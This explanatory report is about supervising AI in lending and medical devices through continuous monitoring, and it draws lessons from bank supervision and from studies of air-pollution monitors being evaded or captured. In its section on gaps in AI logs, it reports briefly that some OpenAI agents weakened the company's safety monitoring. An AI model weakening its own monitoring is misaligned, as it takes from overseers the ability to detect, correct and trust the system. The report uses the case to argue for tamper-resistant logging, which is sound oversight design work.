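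In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the discussion paper describes repeating benchmark tests periodically, having clinicians review samples of a device's output, and watching for drift. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty when it authorises a device in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards.

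That exchange could be sensible for a system that nobody can test fully in advance. But it protects patients only if monitoring detects faults quickly and somebody can withdraw the device. It also exposes the first patients to faults that a longer review might have caught. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is far from being a rule. It states that it proposes no change in policy and does not address whether the agency would need new legal powers.

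The FDA has also started some practical work. On 3 December, ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in actual use, and it has been looking for hospitals to help develop the method. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is also among the agency's priorities for new device guidance in fiscal year 2027.

The EU has gone further and made monitoring a legal duty. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use. The deployer must monitor how the system operates and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Banks must keep these logs with the records that financial-services law already requires. For other deployers, the six-month minimum is shorter than a yearly inspection cycle, so a company inspected in March could already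 have deleted its logs from the previous August.

The Commission originally had to prescribe a common monitoring plan for all providers. According to the Council of the EU, it proposed dropping this requirement to allow more flexibility. It plans to offer a voluntary template instead, according to Commission text in EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. A provider that designs its own plan can fit it to its system, but supervisors will find it harder to compare providers that measure different things.

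The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* lists a step on post-market monitoring as in force from 2 August 2026, but the main duties for credit-scoring systems start on 2 December 2027. It is not clear how much providers of these systems have to monitor in between.

Bank supervisors have the most experience with monitoring from a distance. Federal Reserve staff analyse hundreds of figures from banks' financial reports, such as overdue loans and capital ratios. *The Value of Regulators as Monitors* explains that they use the results to draw up watch lists and lists of outliers, and to compare each bank with others of similar size. Staff then use these lists and comparisons to decide when to examine a bank and what to look at. The same approach would work for AI if lenders reported comparable measures of their models as well as their finances.

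### Whether remote data can replace visits

If monitoring works well, a supervisor may be tempted to stop visiting. Two studies of US banks bear on this, although neither concerns AI.

The economist Emilio Bisetti studied what happened when the Federal Reserve collected less data. Until early 2006, companies that owned banks had to file detailed accounts every quarter if they had more than $150 million in assets. The Federal Reserve then raised the limit to $500 million, which exempted about 1,400 companies. In the versions Bisetti describes, the quarterly form is 65 pages long and the yearly form that replaced it is eight. Two of the groups that staff used to compare companies shrank from a combined 1,425 companies to 172, according to the 2019 draft of *The Value of Regulators as Monitors*.

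Bisetti compared listed companies just below the new limit with those just above it. The exemption depended on their size in June 2005, five months before the Federal Reserve announced the change, so they could not have shrunk to qualify. Relative to the larger companies, the exempt companies' ratio of market value to book equity fell 7%, a loss of about $4 million per company on average. They also spent 25% more on internal controls. In the following years, banks just below the limit set aside less for loan losses than their circumstances seemed to warrant, especially during the financial crisis.

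Investors apparently valued the supervisors' attention more than the published accounts. In the 2019 draft, companies that voluntarily kept filing the long form lost about as much value as the others. Off-site monitoring therefore seems to make it harder for managers to hide bad results. However, the study covers only small listed companies, and a higher share price doesn't show that customers were better treated.

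The study also does not show that data can replace visits, because examiners kept visiting these banks. Bisetti thinks the two kinds of supervision have different roles and that off-site surveillance may not restrain risk-taking as well as inspections do. The 2019 draft found that the loss of value did not come from changes in the banks' risk. By contrast, the thrifts that lost most of their supervision in the 1980s took much more risk.

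The pandemic provided a more direct test, because examiners had to work remotely. Shin (2022), in *The Effect of Off-Site Examination*, compared banks far from their supervisor's field office with banks near it. Examiners are likely to know less informally about a distant bank, so they should lose more by examining it remotely. Distant banks did take more risk, as measured by risk-weighted assets, and became less cautious about preparing for loan losses. Those that moved into riskier loans were also less profitable, mostly when they had little capital.

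This suggests that visits restrain banks in ways that remote work does not. But distance from a field office is not random, and distant banks probably serve more rural customers, whom the pandemic affected differently. Emergency government-backed loans carried a risk weight of zero, so a bank that made fewer of them would look riskier on this measure. The examiners were also doing their usual work from home at short notice, without daily data from a system built for remote supervision.

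A supervisor of AI could learn more remotely than these examiners did, since it can test software from anywhere, but it would still miss much of what people say in conversation. Logs can show that a reviewer never overrules the model, but the supervisor may have to talk to the reviewer to learn that the last person who did so lost a bonus. FDA investigators mostly preferred to inspect in person too. Using data to choose when and where to visit, as the Federal Reserve does, seems better than using it to replace visits.

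### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

Monitoring is expensive, especially if people have to check the results, and it can favour large organisations. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025) answered the FDA's request on behalf of nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health organisations. 24x7 reported the association's concern that small, rural and safety-net hospitals may lack the staff and technology to do this monitoring. Small lenders have the same difficulty.

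The think tank Paragon Health Institute suggests a cheaper approach for medical devices. Manufacturers would periodically rerun existing tests, and health systems would pool their results in registries that could reveal harmful trends. Pooling also makes rare faults easier to detect. If a fault affects one application in 2,000, a lender with 500 applications a month would see one case every four months, while a hundred such lenders would together see 25 a month.

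Pooled totals also protect privacy better than individual records, though not completely. If only three self-employed people in a small town apply in a week, a table by town and occupation makes them easy to identify. The supervisor could refuse to collect figures for groups smaller than 20, but it would then miss a fault affecting a small group until enough cases had built up. Rao and colleagues found the same conflict between privacy and detail in research on how people use AI systems. Direct access increases the privacy risk, because a supervisor that holds every lender's files is an attractive target for hackers.

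A lender can report refusals, complaints and overturned decisions without revealing how the vendor built the model, so trade secrets need not prevent this reporting. Secrecy becomes a problem when the supervisor wants to know why the figures changed. The FDA's discussion paper suggests that developers of general-purpose models could give the agency a confidential file, which device makers could refer to in their own applications. Bank supervisors could keep a similar file on each vendor, updated whenever the model changed, so that the vendor would not have to disclose its secrets to every lender.

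### Harms that the data miss

Some harms appear too late to trigger an alarm while the model is still in use. If a model approves loans that people cannot afford, the missed payments may start long after the vendor has replaced that model. The lender should therefore record which model version approved each loan, and keep tracking the loan after that version is retired.

Other harms leave no record at the lender. A customer-service assistant might tell people they have no chance of getting a card, so they never apply. A rejected applicant may blame their own finances and not complain. A fault can also cause thousands of people losses too small for any of them to notice.

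ECRI has found too little data on AI errors in health care and is asking clinicians to report any mistake to which an AI tool may have contributed. Such reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. But they depend on someone recognising the mistake, so a small number of reports is poor evidence of safety, as New York City's low number of complaints showed.

A supervisor can also look for unrecorded harms by surveying people who started an application and gave up. It could also check credit-bureau records to see whether people the model refused obtained loans elsewhere and repaid them. A large difference between groups would be a good reason to investigate, although repayment would not prove that a refusal was wrong, since the other lender may have charged a much higher rate.

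### When the supervisor can see everything

Direct access exposes the supervisor to blame for problems it fails to act on. Suppose its computers flag the lender's model in June, staff leave the alert unreviewed among hundreds of others, and a newspaper reveals in December that the model wrongly refused loans to thousands of people. The lender can then argue that the supervisor had the same data and did not object, and the public may reasonably ask why it did not act.

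Fear of blame could lead staff to demand action on every alarm, including the false ones, or lead the supervisor to avoid collecting data that could embarrass it later. Lenders might also watch their own systems less carefully if they thought the supervisor was watching them. In Bisetti's study, companies spent more on internal controls after the Federal Reserve reduced its surveillance, which gives some support to this concern.

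The supervisor can reduce the problem by stating in its rules that access to data is not approval, and that the lender must act on its own alarms first. Similarly, submitting the FDA's proposed file on a general-purpose model would not authorise the model for any use, and device makers would remain responsible for showing that their products are safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

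A supervisor should base the number of measures it collects on how many alarms its staff can investigate, because a disclaimer will not protect it if it collects far more than it can read. If staff can handle 250 false alarms a year, and each measure has a 0.1% chance of causing one each day, the supervisor can follow about 680 measures. For 500 systems, that is little more than one measure each. The lenders can monitor the other nine measures for each system themselves and keep the results for examiners.

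## Where continuous monitoring falls short: evidence from air pollution

Continuous monitoring can miss a problem if the monitor is off at the time or if somebody alters the readings. Researchers can check air pollution monitoring for both, because NASA satellites pass over the United States and China every day, whether or not the monitors on the ground are running.

### A public schedule of one day in six

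The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits on particles in the air, and state and local agencies run the monitors that show whether each county meets them. A county that fails faces expensive restrictions on its factories and can lose federal highway money. A traditional monitor draws air through a filter that a technician has to collect, so the EPA lets some sites take readings only every third or sixth day. It used to publish the full year's dates on its website.

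In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare particle pollution on monitored and unmonitored days near 1,193 sites on the one-in-six schedule. The satellite estimates particle levels from how much sunlight the particles block. Because the schedule rotates through the days of the week, weekends and weather should affect monitored and unmonitored days equally.

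Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, a gap about as large as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. Pollution was roughly level across the five unmonitored days and dropped sharply on the monitored day. Zou found no such gap around sites with daily monitoring, or around more than 800 sites that mostly followed the same calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. When 490 monitoring sites closed, the gap around them disappeared.

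After those closures, pollution rose on the days that would have been monitored and hardly changed on the others. This suggests polluters had briefly cut back on monitored days rather than moving their pollution to unmonitored ones. The unmonitored days were therefore no worse than normal, but the readings made the air look cleaner than it usually was.

The gap was much larger than average, at more than 7%, in counties where the fine-particle level had been above the annual limit in the previous month. Zou found no gap where the level had been far below the limit. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many jobs in wood-product manufacturing. Wood-product plants run at only about 60% of capacity, so they can probably move production by a day more easily than a coal power station can.

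### The part local governments played

A factory acting alone has little reason to follow the schedule, because the limits apply to the whole county. It also rarely knows last month's readings. Local agencies do know them, and they can ask the public to pollute less. Many issue warnings on days when they expect bad air, urging people to drive less and save energy.

Zou examined 6,232 of these warnings and found that agencies were about 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day. The schedule seems to have affected about 100 warnings. This is good evidence that some local governments responded to the schedule, but 100 warnings are far too few to explain the whole gap. There is also no direct evidence that officials coordinated with factories.

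### The Inspector General's evaluation

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA’s Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) covers 2014 to 2020. The office, the agency's internal watchdog, used fine-particle estimates from a model that combines satellite data, weather and ground readings. Its results differ from Zou's in several ways.

| Monitoring schedule | Zou, 2001–2013 | EPA Office of Inspector General, 2014–2020 |
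|---|---|---|
| One day in six | 1.6% more pollution on unmonitored days | Inconclusive |
| One day in three | Less than 0.3%, not statistically significant | About 9% more when offline |
| Every day | No gap on the days when one-in-six sites were off | About 4% more when offline |

The figures for daily sites measure different things. Zou used these sites as a comparison group, so most of their monitors were running on the days in question. The Inspector General's office looked at days when daily monitors had stopped. These monitors should stop only for faults and maintenance, so a 4% gap would suggest that readings tend to go missing when pollution is higher.

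Both the 9% and the 4% come from a simple comparison in which the office did not adjust for season or location, or remove wildfires. If monitors in polluted areas stop more often than others, the average gap could be large even if no monitor stopped when pollution near it was unusually high.

The office also compared the air at each site when the site was online and when it was offline, which is more convincing. Of 423 intermittent sites, 151 (35.7%) had significantly worse air when they were offline, and only 17 had significantly better air. Among 609 daily sites, 22 had worse air when offline and 24 had better air. Many intermittent sites therefore seem to miss pollution, but the evidence for a general problem at daily sites is weak.

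The missing pollution could change which areas have to clean up their air. The office found 173 sites, some monitored intermittently and some daily, where the air was worse when the monitor was offline. When it accounted for the gap at each site, 31 of them (18%) went from meeting the annual limit to exceeding it.

None of this establishes intent at any site, as the office stresses. The EPA replied that its own analyses, which it did not share, did not support the findings. The results are a good reason to investigate the 173 sites, but not enough to accuse anyone who runs them.

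### Restricting the schedule and screening the data

The EPA Office of Inspector General recommended two remedies, and the EPA accepted both. The first was to restrict access to the schedule. In December 2024 the EPA committed to stop posting it publicly and to give it only to air agencies and others who need it.

This will probably achieve little on its own. The schedule is regular, so a factory that learns one monitoring date can work out the rest by counting forward three or six days at a time. Local governments also continue to receive the schedule, even though Zou's evidence suggests that some of them were responding to it.

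Random sampling dates would be harder to predict, but they make work harder for the technicians who collect the filters. Continuous monitors need no sampling dates and now cost less to run, at about $22,000 a year compared with $41,000 for filter-based monitors. The share of fine-particle sites that sample intermittently fell from 58% in 2014 to 20% in 2023.

The other remedy was to screen every site regularly against satellite or other outside data and follow up on the suspicious ones. The EPA promised a tool for fine particles by 30 January 2026. Manual checks cover very little of the data. In a 2024 audit of the San Francisco Bay Area's air agency, EPA staff selected about 20 data points for detailed review. The Inspector General's office estimated that the agency would submit about 446,000 data points on fine particles alone over the three years an audit covers.

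Continuous monitors can also help polluters who can see the readings. In 2017 Texas gave a company data every five minutes, which the company allegedly used to adjust its emissions and lower the readings at a nearby monitor. Oklahoma gave one of the company's plants similar access, then withdrew it after receiving a similar allegation.

An AI supervisor that keeps its tests secret should therefore also withhold the results until it has finished testing.

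### Monitors that stop when pollution is forecast

States generally have to submit only 75% of a monitor's scheduled readings each quarter, and the EPA ignores most missing days. Those missing days can hide a lot of pollution. Suppose a site averages 8 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre on 68 days of a 90-day quarter and 18 on the other 22. The true average is 10.4, above the annual limit of 9. If the monitor is off on those 22 days, the reported average is 8, which is below the limit.

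In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested whether air monitors stop when local agencies expect bad air. They inferred these expectations from the agencies' own pollution alerts.

A monitor in Jersey City stopped recording data for 13 days in September 2013, around the time lane closures near the George Washington Bridge caused huge traffic jams. The EPA blamed an equipment malfunction. Over seven years, the monitor normally recorded data on about 88% of days, but that rate fell by about a third on days with air pollution alerts.

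Mu and colleagues then tested 1,359 monitors that were supposed to run every day. For each one, they compared the change around real alerts with the change around thousands of sets of randomly chosen dates. About 159 monitors (11.7%) showed a statistically significant change, usually more missing data. Chance alone would produce about 68, so a fair number of the 159 may be false positives. But monitors were more likely to show a significant change in counties that had failed the federal limits, and 60% of those that did were in 14 metropolitan areas.

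EPA officials suggested to Mu and colleagues that agencies might be taking monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for a pollution episode. The researchers replied that, if so, the maintenance made the monitors miss the peak. Their reply is fair as far as the data are concerned, because the readings understate pollution whatever the agencies' motive.

### Automated monitoring in China

Evidence from China shows how much automation can improve reporting. Before 2012, local environmental bureaus collected pollution data and sent them to the central government without outside validation. They could leave out very polluted hours or report lower numbers. The government then began connecting the monitors to a system that sent readings directly to Beijing in real time.

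Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, studied 654 monitoring stations in 123 cities. As soon as a city automated its reporting, reported levels of PM10, which includes coarse particles, jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, about 35% of the average level afterwards. The instruments and methods for measuring PM10 had not changed, and satellite data showed no jump in actual pollution. Of the 74 cities with good enough data to test individually, 33 showed signs of underreporting. Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reproduced the main results and found them robust.

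Even after monitoring was automated, local officials ran the stations, and some sprayed water near the sensors to lower the readings. In 2016 the central government handed the stations to six private firms that it chose and paid itself.

In *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) found that cities then became much more likely to give other government contracts to the firm that ran their stations. After a city signed such a contract, its reported pollution fell but satellite readings did not. Local authorities also took fewer air pollution enforcement actions against factories near the stations. The researchers roughly estimate that in these cities, collusion cancelled out at least 65% of any improvement from the reform.

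Continuous monitors inside smokestacks have a similar weakness. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compares their readings with satellite data after China tightened its limits on sulphur dioxide in July 2014. The study used data from 256 plants in four provinces, according to MIT's *Checking China's pollution by satellite*. The smokestack monitors showed a 13.9% fall in sulphur dioxide, while the satellites showed a fall about half as large.

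A satellite also picks up sulphur dioxide from other sources nearby, so the difference does not prove that plants cheated. It is more suspicious that the plants' data agreed least with the satellite data in the regions with the toughest new limits, where plants had the most to gain from reporting low figures.

### Treating gaps in AI logs as evidence

An AI supervisor can test a lender's logs the way Mu and colleagues tested pollution monitors. The supervisor needs a list of days when the lender expected trouble, such as the dates its vendor had announced for model updates.

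Suppose the logs are missing on 5% of all days, but on five of the 12 days with announced updates. If gaps occurred at random, five or more would fall on those 12 days only about once in 5,000 cases. The updates might have interrupted the logging, so the supervisor should check whether other lenders with the same vendor lost their logs too. It should also check when each gap began, because an update can't have caused a gap that started the day before it.

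The supervisor can run this test only if it can tell missing records from a day with little activity. The logging system could number every record, so that a deletion leaves a gap in the sequence, and send the supervisor a short signal every hour. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened its safety monitoring, so these signals should go somewhere the AI system cannot change.

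Supervisors can also discourage gaps in the data by filling them with unfavourable estimates. Mu and colleagues describe how the EPA does this for power plants in its Acid Rain Program. For example, if a plant's hourly record of sulphur dioxide is less than 90% complete, the EPA fills each gap with the highest value from the previous 720 hours. Compliance in the programme is nearly perfect.

Suppose a lender has logs for 80% of its decisions, with an error rate of 2%, and its worst week had a rate of 10%. If the supervisor assumes 10% for the missing decisions, the overall rate is

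0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%

With a limit of 3%, the lender would pass if judged on its logs alone but fail once the supervisor filled in the gaps. This rule is harsh on a lender whose server really did fail, so the supervisor might tolerate gaps of up to 1% or 2%. But it should not ignore missing decisions, because that treats them as if they were average.

### What nobody measures

In Zou's study, pollution on unmonitored days didn't rise above normal, but a lender's unmeasured work could become worse than normal. If a supervisor measures only how many credit-card refusals the lender's staff review, the lender may move reviewers from car loans to credit cards. Card applicants then get better decisions and car buyers get worse ones, while the reported figures improve. To discourage this, the supervisor could ask for past figures on a randomly chosen product that lenders don't normally report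 on.

### A source the deployer does not control

All of these studies used satellites to find the problem or to check it, except for the one by Mu and colleagues, which used the agencies' own alerts. Satellite measurements are much cruder than those from ground monitors. The satellite Zou used passes over at about 10:30 in the morning, can't measure particles through cloud and can't distinguish those near the ground from those higher up. But when a firm can influence a precise measure, a rough one outside its control can still reveal a large error.

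For a lender, one such source is the vendor's bill. If the vendor charged for 310,000 decisions in a month and the lender's logs contain 290,000, the supervisor should ask about the other 20,000, which may be tests or repeated requests.

The vendor is not fully independent, though, because it wants to keep the lender as a customer. A firm that the supervisor hires to monitor lenders could have the same conflict if it also sells them software. China's experience suggests that the supervisor should ban such sales, or at least require both sides to disclose them. A ban could discourage good firms from bidding for the monitoring work, which Fisman and colleagues suspect is why China did not impose one.

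The lender has less control over complaints to a public body and the supervisor's own test applications. These can reveal a large discrepancy at a single lender, but small ones are much harder to find. Zou needed 13 years of data from more than a thousand sites to measure a gap of 1.6%.
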